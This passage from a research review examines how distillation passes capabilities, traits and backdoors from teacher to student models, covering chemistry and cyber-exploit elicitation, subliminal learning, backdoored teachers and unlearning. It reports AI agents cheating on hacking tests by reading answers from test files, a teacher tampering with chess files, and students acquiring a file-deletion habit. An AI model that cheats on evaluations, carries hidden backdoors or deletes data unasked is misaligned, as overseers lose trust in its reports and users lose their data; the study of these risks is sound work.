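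A student could also pick up a style specific to the field, such as giving an exact figure for every step, right or wrong. The judge model rewards detail and misses many errors, so it would sometimes give credit for this. It agreed with experts 88 per cent of the time, which makes a large effect less likely. But the answers compared in that test came from the original student, the trained student and Claude, and some comparisons were probably easy.

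It is harder to tell whether the student gained new knowledge or the training elicited what it already knew. The paper calls the method an "elicitation attack" but also describes it as an attempt to transfer the teacher's scientific abilities. The control in which the student trained on its own answers shows that fine-tuning alone does little. The student may still have had the knowledge, because a model's ordinary answers may be poor demonstrations of the best it can do. The textbook control used only school to undergraduate texts, so specialist literature might have been able to replace the teacher.

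The amount of data needed can help distinguish teaching a student new skills from eliciting ones it already had. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with password-locked models, a few good demonstrations often restored most of a hidden ability. Elicitation may therefore explain the results on chemistry tasks where the student levelled off after 500 examples. On tasks where it was still improving at 10,000, it was more likely learning something new. The benefit of a stronger teacher fits either explanation, because better demonstrations can both teach more and elicit more.

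The student plausibly learned general methods from the teacher and combined them with facts about the weapons from its original training, which would make the result an example of a skill transferring to new problems. The facts are unlikely to have come from the teacher, since the researchers screened the data for dangerous substances.

The main comparisons used only teachers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they don't show whether a strong open-weight teacher would work equally well. It probably would if the gain is mostly elicitation.

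### Reasoning traces and cyberattacks

In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI argues that exact reasoning traces should be protected for cyber safety reasons. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), describes the design and results of the underlying experiment and reproduces figures from OpenAI's charts.

OpenAI had an "Astra-class" teacher model, named after its GPT-6 Astra line, do coding and defensive security work. It then trained one copy of a student model on summaries of the teacher's reasoning, which customers can see, and another copy on the full traces, which OpenAI hides. Both copies went through light reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, before taking two cybersecurity tests. OpenAI varied how many tokens the students could use for reasoning, up to about 520,000 by a weighted count.

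| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries, per cent | Trained on full traces, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, largest budget, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, largest budget, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, about 16,000 tokens, after | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget, before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

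With the largest token budget, the student trained on full traces did better on both tests than the student trained on summaries. With about 16,000 tokens, it did worse on ExploitBench, possibly because it had learned from its teacher to reason at length and ran out of room before it could finish. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to the maximum added 22 points to its score but only 8 to the other student's. Part of what the full traces taught may therefore be how to use a long budget well, rather than anything specific to security. That would still help an attacker who could pay for long runs.

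Reinforcement learning mattered more than the kind of trace. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5 to 30.6 per cent, while the student trained on full traces finished only about 8 points higher. Such a large gain from light training suggests that the student trained on summaries already had much of the ability, from its original training or from the summaries, and needed practice using it. On ExploitBench, however, reinforcement learning widened the lead of full traces from about 6 points to about 10.

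OpenAI concludes that large quantities of full traces, even from authorised work, can teach skills that a student then applies more widely, and that protecting the traces limits this transfer. The scores suggest that this student learned more from full traces than from summaries, at least when it had a large budget. To measure how much it learned from the teacher overall, OpenAI would have to compare the two copies with the untrained student and with a third copy that received only reinforcement learning, but the figures in 日本時事新聞 include scores for neither. They also omit the teacher's score, so it is unknown how much of the gap between student and teacher was closed.

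The experiment covered one student and one training procedure, and OpenAI plans to test others. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning private. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, data easily obtained from commercial models improved students' reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. If the same is true of cyberattacks, hiding the traces would protect less than OpenAI's figures suggest.

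The training tasks were also closer to the test tasks here than in the chemistry study. Fixing a software flaw and exploiting it both require understanding the flaw and working out how to trigger it, so it isn't surprising that training on defensive work improved scores on tests of attack. A developer therefore can't prevent the transfer by selling only defensive help.

### Would a higher cyber score help an attacker?

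*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the patch that fixed it. The model earns credit for up to 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code, through causing a crash, to running code of its choice. Automatic checks confirm each ability with randomised challenges, so a model can't earn credit just by claiming success.

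The higher steps are much harder than the lower ones. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, ran code of its choice, and it did so for only one flaw. An unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, succeeded on 18 of the 41 flaws.

A rise from 26.2 to 36.0 per cent could therefore mean that the student caused more crashes, which would be of limited use to an attacker, or that it completed more attacks, which would make it considerably more dangerous. The test also included only 41 flaws, so a few of them could account for the whole difference.

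*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is broader but stops at an earlier stage. It contains 344 known flaws from two browser engines and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model must write an input that triggers the flaw, but it doesn't have to take control of anything. A second model judges whether the input triggered the right flaw, and the researchers found its verdicts correct in nearly all cases.

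The best system tested, which used GPT-5.5, solved 58 per cent of the 344 tasks. GLM-5, an open-weight model from China, solved 13, or just under 4 per cent. OpenAI's student scored 38.4 per cent after training on full traces. This suggests that the student was far ahead of that spring's open-weight models, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI may have used different tools and budgets. Open-weight models have since improved. A Japanese government evaluation found that GLM-5.3, a later version of GLM-5, was more than twice as capable at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞.

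These benchmarks probably measure something of practical value. Known flaws stay dangerous as long as people run unpatched software. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working attack based on any of the flaws in ExploitBench. While building and running SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues also found two previously unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 reward.

But neither test includes the other steps of a real attack, such as choosing a target, finding out what software it runs, getting the malicious input to it and avoiding detection. A model that can exploit a browser flaw when given the patch may be unable to carry out those steps, and an attacker who can already carry them out may have other ways to get a working exploit.

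Models can also pass cyber tests without using the skill being tested. Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking exercises and had every attempt checked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. On average, models passed 41.5 per cent of the exercises, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating.

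ExploitBench's automatic checks would stop a model from faking a result but would not, by themselves, stop it from copying a published attack on the same flaw. If a teacher's traces include looking up solutions, a student might learn to cheat the same way, and its score would then rise by more than its skill. Anyone who repeats OpenAI's experiment should therefore check how the students passed as well as how often.

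A threat simulation that compared people using the original student with people using the trained student would be more convincing. Neither OpenAI's experiment nor the chemistry study included such a simulation.

There appears to be little public evidence from controlled experiments on what a security agent learns from a teacher's trajectories. Several teams have trained open-weight models for cybersecurity, some on reasoning that stronger models wrote, mostly so that defenders can run a model on their own computers. These teams aim to build a useful model, so a higher score may reflect a better base model, better data or more training.

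### Where evidence is missing

There appears to be no public biology experiment comparable to the chemistry study. This is a serious gap because biological weapons are among the threats that developers' policies cover most often.

The chemistry result is a poor guide to what such an experiment would find. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that transfer fell sharply when the training subject was further from the tested one, even between branches of the same science. Broad science training from a strong teacher may therefore add little to a student's skill in any particular hazardous area, and the harmless subjects that do help would have to be identified separately for each hazard.

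Biology may also depend more than chemistry on specific facts that a student can't work out for itself. If the teacher's safeguards withhold the most dangerous facts, harmless answers might improve the student's reasoning about biology without giving it the information it needs. Transfer would then be weaker than in chemistry. But an open-weight student may have seen many of those facts in its original training, or be able to look them up. In that case, it could be better reasoning that the student lacked.

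Written answers may also matter less in biology, where a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is often thought to be a major obstacle for novices. A student could close most of the gap to its teacher on written questions without helping a novice succeed in a laboratory. But it could also learn to diagnose failed experiments, which would help with that obstacle. Only a test of people doing harmless laboratory work with each version of the student could settle whether what it learned helps in practice.

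Automated AI research is the one major hazard on which ordinary teacher-student experiments already provide evidence, because the dangerous ability is ordinary research done well and fast rather than a separate subject. It mainly requires coding, mathematics and the ability to run experiments, and students readily learn the first two from a teacher's reasoning. But the existing experiments mostly used short problems, so they don't show whether a student can learn from its teacher how to run a long research project.

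## Can a student pick up traits and backdoors from data that look harmless?

In what researchers call subliminal learning, a student picks up some of its teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. For example, a teacher that names the owl as its favourite animal may write only lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists starts to name the owl too. The training data in the chemistry and cybersecurity experiments were also harmless, but they were closely related to the skill being tested. If an unsafe habit can pass through seemingly unrelated data, a company could check every line of its training data and still end up with an unsafe model.

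### From numbers to a favourite animal

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats their procedure, which has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of every conversation) saying that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
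2. The teacher continues short sequences of numbers. Given 192, 437 and 362, it might write 654, 823 and 571.
3. A filter discards any response that refers to the trait. In the strictest version, it discards anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining responses, without the owl instruction. This copy is the student.

A control student trains the same way on numbers the same model generates without the owl instruction. Comparing the two students shows how much of any change comes from the trait.

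The effect can be large. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats. With the training method that passed on this preference most strongly, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time.

Numbers can carry a preference because the system prompt slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for everything it writes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes two earlier proposals about how this works. According to one, a model cannot represent all its tokens independently, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated numbers. According to the other, the preference passes through divergence tokens, the positions where a teacher with the trait would choose a different next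 token from a teacher without it. When researchers excluded those positions from training, the effect disappeared.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the system prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to its internal activations, and that training on these tokens leads the student to reproduce that vector. In the paper's experiments, students learned the vector even when the trait didn't appear in their answers.

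A student can pick up some of a teacher's preference just from how often the teacher uses each number. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only those frequencies. In small Pythia models, students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent as much of the preference as students trained on the original sequences. In OLMo models, they acquired only 5 to 36 per cent as much, so there the signal depended more on the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

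### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's (as restated in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

A simplified version with a squared-error loss shows why. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training data respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by

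$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product is positive whenever the teacher's and student's outputs on the training data differ, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as the same model, with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both at zero. The model's answer to number questions is $a+b$, and its liking for owls is $a$. Someone raises the teacher's $a$ to 0.1, so its answer to number questions also rises to 0.1. A student trained only on number questions can match this answer by raising either parameter, and gradient descent raises both equally, to 0.05. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls. If the liking for owls were $a-b$ instead, the student would still match the teacher's answer, but its liking for owls would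 stay at zero because $a$ and $b$ rise equally.

The theorem therefore guarantees that the student's parameters move closer to the teacher's, but not that the trait appears. It covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, so it doesn't strictly apply to most of the experiments, which change only the teacher's system prompt.

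If the student starts from a different model than the teacher, the parameters that affect the numbers it generates may be unrelated to its preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues' experiments were consistent with this. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference passed between copies of the same model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

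### Is the effect an artefact?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, $\alpha$ scales the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions it can have. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, because it can change every parameter.

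Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number sequences and found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended heavily on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9 per cent.

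In November, Feng and colleagues showed that transfer had risen and then fallen with rank because the same learning rate was used for every rank, while low ranks need a higher one. With the rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. Full fine-tuning on 25,800 sequences produced a student that named the cat only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent at rank 1. But with 500,000 sequences, the preference transferred strongly under full fine-tuning and at every rank they tested.

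They suggest that a preference such as loving cats is a simple change to the model, which a student adopts more easily when it is restricted or has many examples. A flexible student with few examples can memorise them instead. Students with high-rank corrections picked up less of the preference from 40 rounds of training on 10,000 sequences than from two rounds on 25,800. Feng and colleagues reported each student's results at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary training run.

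The claim that the effect exists only with LoRA is therefore wrong. Tang and colleagues also observed it when fully fine-tuning a model with 160 million parameters. The finding that the effect depends on the wording around the question still stands.

Tang and colleagues also found that traits can pass between a teacher and student with different starting points, although transfer is much stronger when they share one. They trained many students on number sequences and looked at those that preferred the chosen animal more than every control did. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, the median rise in the probability of that animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their original training data, it was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports substantially weaker transfer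 between different models.

The gap was smaller when the teacher scored text that the student wrote. With this form of on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But the scoring included the teacher's probabilities for animal names even when the text contained no such names. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the scoring in a smaller set of tests, transfer fell sharply.

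A developer that distils one version of its model into another is therefore more exposed than an outsider who trains an unrelated open-weight model on text bought through an API.

### Unsafe habits in agents

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested a trait that could do harm, a habit of deleting files, rather than a harmless one such as a favourite animal. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories and writing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest. They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something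 or choose a reversible action.

Two control students came from teachers without the deletion habit. One teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion. The table gives the results in per cent. In the multi-turn test, the agent could look up information before acting, and its actions took effect in a simulated environment.

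| Student | Single-turn test, destructive action first | Multi-turn test, destructive action first | Multi-turn episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

In the single-turn test, the student of the deletion teacher chose a destructive action 34.3 percentage points more often than the untrained model. The controls also rose, so part of this increase did not come from the deletion habit. The fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and their students learned to do the same. The test in which agents could investigate first gives a better estimate of the habit's effect. There, the controls fell back to near the untrained model's level, but the student of the deletion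 teacher stayed 20.0 points above the reversible-action control.

The estimate is still rough because three training runs of the same single-turn experiment produced rates of 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent. Deleting one overlooked example from the training data and retraining raised the lowest rate to 27.8 per cent. The habit also passed from Llama to a Qwen model, but the average rise was only 9.3 points, and one of the three runs scored below the untrained model.

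Filtering may itself have passed on information about the teacher's habit. The deletion teacher proposed destructive actions so often, even on safe tasks, that the filter removed between 39 and 84 per cent of its plans. The mix of remaining tasks could therefore reflect the habit, even if every surviving plan was harmless. Transfer tended to be stronger when the filter had removed more, although a stronger habit in the teacher could explain both. The filter removed less data from larger models, and they still passed on the habit, so heavy filtering isn't necessary for the effect.

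Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to delete things mainly when a trigger phrase was present. Its students didn't pick up this conditional habit, and their deletion rates changed by at most one percentage point. The teacher had learned the rule imperfectly, so the result may have more to do with this teacher than with triggers in general.

### Traits that cross model families

Ordinary, correct answers can also carry a disposition from one model family to another. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one that tended to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach its goal and one that tended to avoid the risk. Both then answered the same science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could solve, so the training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

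Students built from other models got better at answering such questions and also moved towards their teacher's disposition. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 52 per cent of test scenarios after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, 45 per cent after training on the unmodified teacher's, and 28 per cent after training on the harm-accepting teacher's. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers, with 59 per cent against 31 per cent.

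However, Granite showed little difference when teachers based on a Mistral model supplied the answers. The students also didn't consistently follow their teachers in how often they complied with openly harmful requests.

These answers were ordinary prose, so the effect may differ from subliminal learning through numbers. A teacher that accepts harm may choose slightly different words even when it explains a physics problem. Tang and Yen found divergence tokens at about 2 per cent of positions, mostly ordinary words and formatting. Excluding these tokens from training cut the gap between Granite's two versions from 23 points to under 10, and the gap for Qwen2.5-7B from 28 to 20. Having another model rewrite all the answers changed the size of the gap but never removed it.

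Later safety training with preference optimisation, a common method, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. After this training, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 66 per cent of scenarios, compared with 73 per cent for the unmodified teacher's student. Before safety training, the unmodified teacher's student had avoided harm in only 45 per cent, so in this case the developer could largely correct the behaviour without knowing where it came from. Another method, fine-tuning on safety examples, made every student much more willing to accept harm.

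### Can skills pass in the same way?

Most of this research concerns preferences and habits, but Dubiński and colleagues also tested skills. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary task that no model could have seen before. After 50,000 examples, the teacher's predictions explained 92 per cent of the variation in the outputs. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday instructions, from which the researchers removed digits and anything related to the task.

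A student from the same base model, trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text, learned to explain 38 per cent of the variation. The best linear formula explains 27 per cent, so the student had learned something about the network's nonlinear behaviour. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer in the right format but explained none of the variation. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

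Training on text alone improved a skill that the student already had in part. After the student trained on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that was good at counting letters, its own accuracy at this task rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In an earlier version of the experiment, accuracy rose to 44.1 per cent, while a control student stayed at 26.6 per cent. The training seems to have drawn out an existing ability more than taught a new one.

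Dubiński and colleagues also steered a teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game's files. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences and probabilities tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. The experiment measured a greater tendency to cheat, but it doesn't show that the numbers taught the students how to do it.

### Backdoors and poisoned teachers

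A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Someone could publish a useful model with a backdoor and hope that others distil it.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this risk with image classifiers in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*. They planted ten kinds of backdoor in teachers and distilled each teacher in several ways. When students trained on the teacher's outputs for 10,000 clean images of the usual kind, no backdoor passed to them. When the trainer had no such images and used synthetic or unrelated ones instead, three to eight of the ten backdoors passed, depending on the method, with success rates above 90 per cent. Synthetic images can contain something like the trigger by accident, because some methods search for images on which teacher and student disagree most. But backdoors also passed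 through unrelated images without triggers, so the teacher's output probabilities must have carried some of the information about the backdoor.

Language models show a similar difference between learning from text and learning from probabilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained some teachers on material from two question-answering benchmarks and others to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students then learned from number sequences or answers to everyday questions, either as text or through the teacher's probabilities. The table gives average percentages across four students. The last row uses the trigger that transferred best, which was made of common words.

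| What the test measured | Untrained | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Answers, text | Answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GPQA Diamond | 26.3 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | 72.7 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Refusals when the trigger was present | 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 57.5 |

Benchmark knowledge passed to students by every route, but the gains were small and most came from single training runs. A control with the smallest student also weakens the GPQA result for number sequences. That student's score rose by 3.5 points with numbers from the benchmark teacher and by 2.0 points with numbers from a teacher that had never seen the benchmark, a difference of 3 of the test's 198 questions. The ARC result is stronger, because the same student scored 56.3 per cent with the benchmark teacher's numbers and 47.4 per cent with the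 other teacher's.

The refusal backdoor hardly passed through text. A teacher that refuses only when a prompt contains the trigger behaves normally on all other prompts, and a student learns little from behaviour that never appears in the sampled data. The teacher's probabilities may still reveal the backdoor. Suppose a teacher begins a refusal once in 10,000 answers to ordinary prompts and once in 1,000 when a prompt contains one of the trigger's words. If 300 of 3,000 prompts contain such a word, the expected number of refusals is fewer than one, so the pattern would probably never appear in a student's training text. A student trained on the probabilities could learn from the tenfold difference in all 300 cases.

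Knowledge of a subject isn't tied to a trigger as a backdoor is. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that learning a benchmark changes the teacher's probabilities in many places, so that even text sampled from the teacher can carry some of the change.

Their result doesn't prove that text is safe, because they used full fine-tuning on only 3,000 examples, and Feng and colleagues would expect little subliminal learning of any kind under those conditions. Dubiński and colleagues passed on a backdoor through text alone, but used 4.5 million number sequences to do it. In another experiment, they used the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 sequences to transfer a rule that made the model answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name.

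API customers rarely see a teacher's full probabilities, so backdoors mainly endanger developers that distil their own models and anyone who distils a downloaded model of uncertain origin.

### What inspecting the data can reveal

Inspecting training data works well against visible problems, because a filter can remove test questions, known triggers, dangerous instructions and explicit examples of a bad habit. Inspection may also catch faint traces. In a variant of subliminal learning called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions, and the preference can pass to other model families even after the answers are filtered. Feng and colleagues report that later studies found subtle hints of the preference in these answers, which people and language models could often identify.

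Data can pass inspection and still be unsafe. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a language model checked the plans that survived keyword filtering for any hint of destructive intent. It had correctly flagged all five destructive test plans that contained no filtered keyword, yet it removed only 1 of 1,200 plans, and students still acquired the deletion habit. A simple statistical classifier could perfectly distinguish the deletion teacher's plans from the original model's. Someone with clean data for comparison could therefore discover that a teacher is unusual, but much of the difference was in writing style, and the harmless control teachers differed in the same way.

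Looking inside the model that reads the data doesn't reliably help either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's internal activations on number sequences from teachers with and without a preference for an animal, and found no sign of the animal. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each piece of training data influences the student. Training only on the lowest-scoring pieces sometimes produced as much subliminal learning as training on a random selection. According to *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), some checks work without knowing the trait, such as scanning a trained student for tokens that have become unusually probable, but others require a suspected trait.

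Egan and colleagues instead examine how training changes the student. They have the same teacher write several datasets on different tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. The trait should change every copy in much the same way, while skills should change them by different amounts. Their estimate of the trait's direction in parameter space is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

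where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change across the copies and $S$ measures how much the changes vary. Suppose three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 0, 5 and 10 in the direction of coding skill. The average change is larger for coding, but dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.3 for coding.

Researchers can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see how the model behaves. The method recovered animal preferences without information about which animal to look for. However, it produces a direction even when no hidden trait exists, and it works only if the trait passes more consistently than the skills do.

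Testing the student's behaviour is more direct, but narrow tests can miss a trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green even more than emerald. In 75.3 per cent of the cases they examined, some other preference grew more than the teacher's own. Feng and colleagues found that many students named "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when answering everyday questions. A useful test therefore covers related behaviours and uses other system prompts as well as the one from training.

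### Habits are not dangerous abilities

A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while most of the traits in these experiments are propensities, or things a model tends to do when it has a choice. The Llama model could already delete files before it learned from the deletion teacher, so its new habit makes it less safe to deploy but wouldn't raise its score on a well-elicited test of dangerous abilities. A developer should test the student's behaviour for such habits, but shouldn't count them as evidence that the teacher has passed on a hazardous skill.

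The transfer of skills is the exception, but none of these studies tested a hazardous skill. The results suggest that training on unrelated data is a poor way to teach one. The random-network task needed a shared base model, the teacher's probabilities and 260,000 pieces of text, and the student still fell far short of its teacher. An outsider would probably learn much more by asking the teacher harmless questions about a closely related subject, as in the chemistry experiment.

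The exception matters more to a developer that distils a public model from a more dangerous internal one with the same base. Removing hazardous text from the training data wouldn't prove that the public model lacks the hazardous skill, so the developer would have to test that model directly. The test should include fine-tuning, because a backdoor can also hide an ability, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models.

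## If a capability is removed from the teacher, does it stay out of the student?

An ability stays out of a student most reliably when a developer suppresses it in the teacher and then trains the student from random starting weights. It can come back if the student already has the knowledge from its own training, or if someone restores the ability in the teacher before training the student.

Three kinds of teacher may fail to help with a hazardous request. A refusing teacher has the ability but declines to use it. An unlearned teacher performs badly on the subject after unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or skills. A filtered teacher never learned the subject because its developer deleted the relevant text from the pretraining data, the large body of text that a model learns from first.

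| Teacher | What its weights contain | What a student can learn from its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | The whole ability | Whatever the ability contributes to its other answers |
| Unlearned | Usually most of the ability, which brief retraining restores | Mainly the poor performance it now shows |
| Filtered | Little of the ability | Little, apart from related skills and anything in documents it receives |

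In the chemistry experiment, the teachers refused hazardous requests, but students trained on their harmless answers still gained hazardous skills. Unlearning and filtering are meant to reduce this transfer by limiting the teacher's own hazardous knowledge.

### Suppression and removal

A model that has unlearned a subject can answer questions about it as badly as a model trained on data filtered to exclude it. Researchers tell them apart with a relearning test. They fine-tune each model on the subject and measure how fast its performance improves. If the unlearned model recovers within a few training steps, unlearning had only suppressed the ability.

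The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places most gradient-based methods at its lowest level of unlearning, where the model stops giving the unwanted answers to ordinary prompts but may keep the knowledge in its parameters. At the next level, training weakens the model's representation of the knowledge, but the knowledge may still be partly recoverable. Refusal training has the same weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an argument that safety fine-tuning often puts a "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact underneath.

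Suppressed knowledge can even return by accident. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers used several methods to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget a set of facts, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 1,000 ordinary instructions. Most of them regained knowledge of the facts.

### A perfect imitation of ignorance

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether better unlearning methods could solve this problem. They trained small models from scratch in two settings. In one, a 100-million-parameter model learned English and Korean, and the researchers wanted to remove its Korean. In the other, a 300-million-parameter model learned arithmetic, and they wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each setting they also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design that never saw the unwanted material.

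The researchers then trained the first model to give the same probabilities as the oracle, on both the wanted and the unwanted material, until the two behaved almost identically. An unlearning method that works on a model's outputs could hardly do better. Yet in the relearning test, this model recovered the unwanted ability much faster than the oracle learned it. When a network with random starting weights was trained to match the same oracle, it learned the ability about as slowly as the oracle did.

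The two imitators gave the same answers and had the same teacher. They differed only in their starting weights, so the fast recovery must have come from what the first model's weights still contained.

### Distilling an unlearned teacher

In practice a developer has no oracle to copy, because making one means filtering all the training data and starting again. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with teachers made by three ordinary unlearning methods:

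- Gradient Difference (GradDiff) raises the model's loss on the unwanted material while lowering it on the material to keep.
- Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads the unwanted material.
- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction on the unwanted material and holds them near their original values on the rest.

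These methods take little compute and look effective. Ten training steps with MaxEnt reduced the arithmetic model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to 1.3 per cent, while its accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent. In the language setting, MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about what a model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The loss on English barely changed.

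The researchers then distilled each unlearned teacher into a randomly initialised student of the same size. Each student trained on the original mixture of wanted and unwanted text and learned to match its teacher's probabilities. The researchers did not have to label or remove the Korean documents, because the teacher's predictions for them contained almost no information about Korean.

In a severe test of relearning, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned every model for 500 steps on the forgotten subject, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and recorded whichever worked best for the attacker at each point. The unlearned teachers relearned the subject quickly, but their students took much longer, in some cases almost as long as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data.

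How well a student resisted relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. RMU did worst in arithmetic, where it left the teacher with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division. That teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the other students, but better than the teacher itself.

A model that relearns a capability slowly can still relearn it. In an online discussion of the paper *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the researchers note that even the model that had never seen multiplication or division reached about 50 per cent accuracy under this attack. A relearning test measures how much training a model needs to regain an ability, and a simple skill close to ones it already has never takes much.

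### Scrambling only part of the weights

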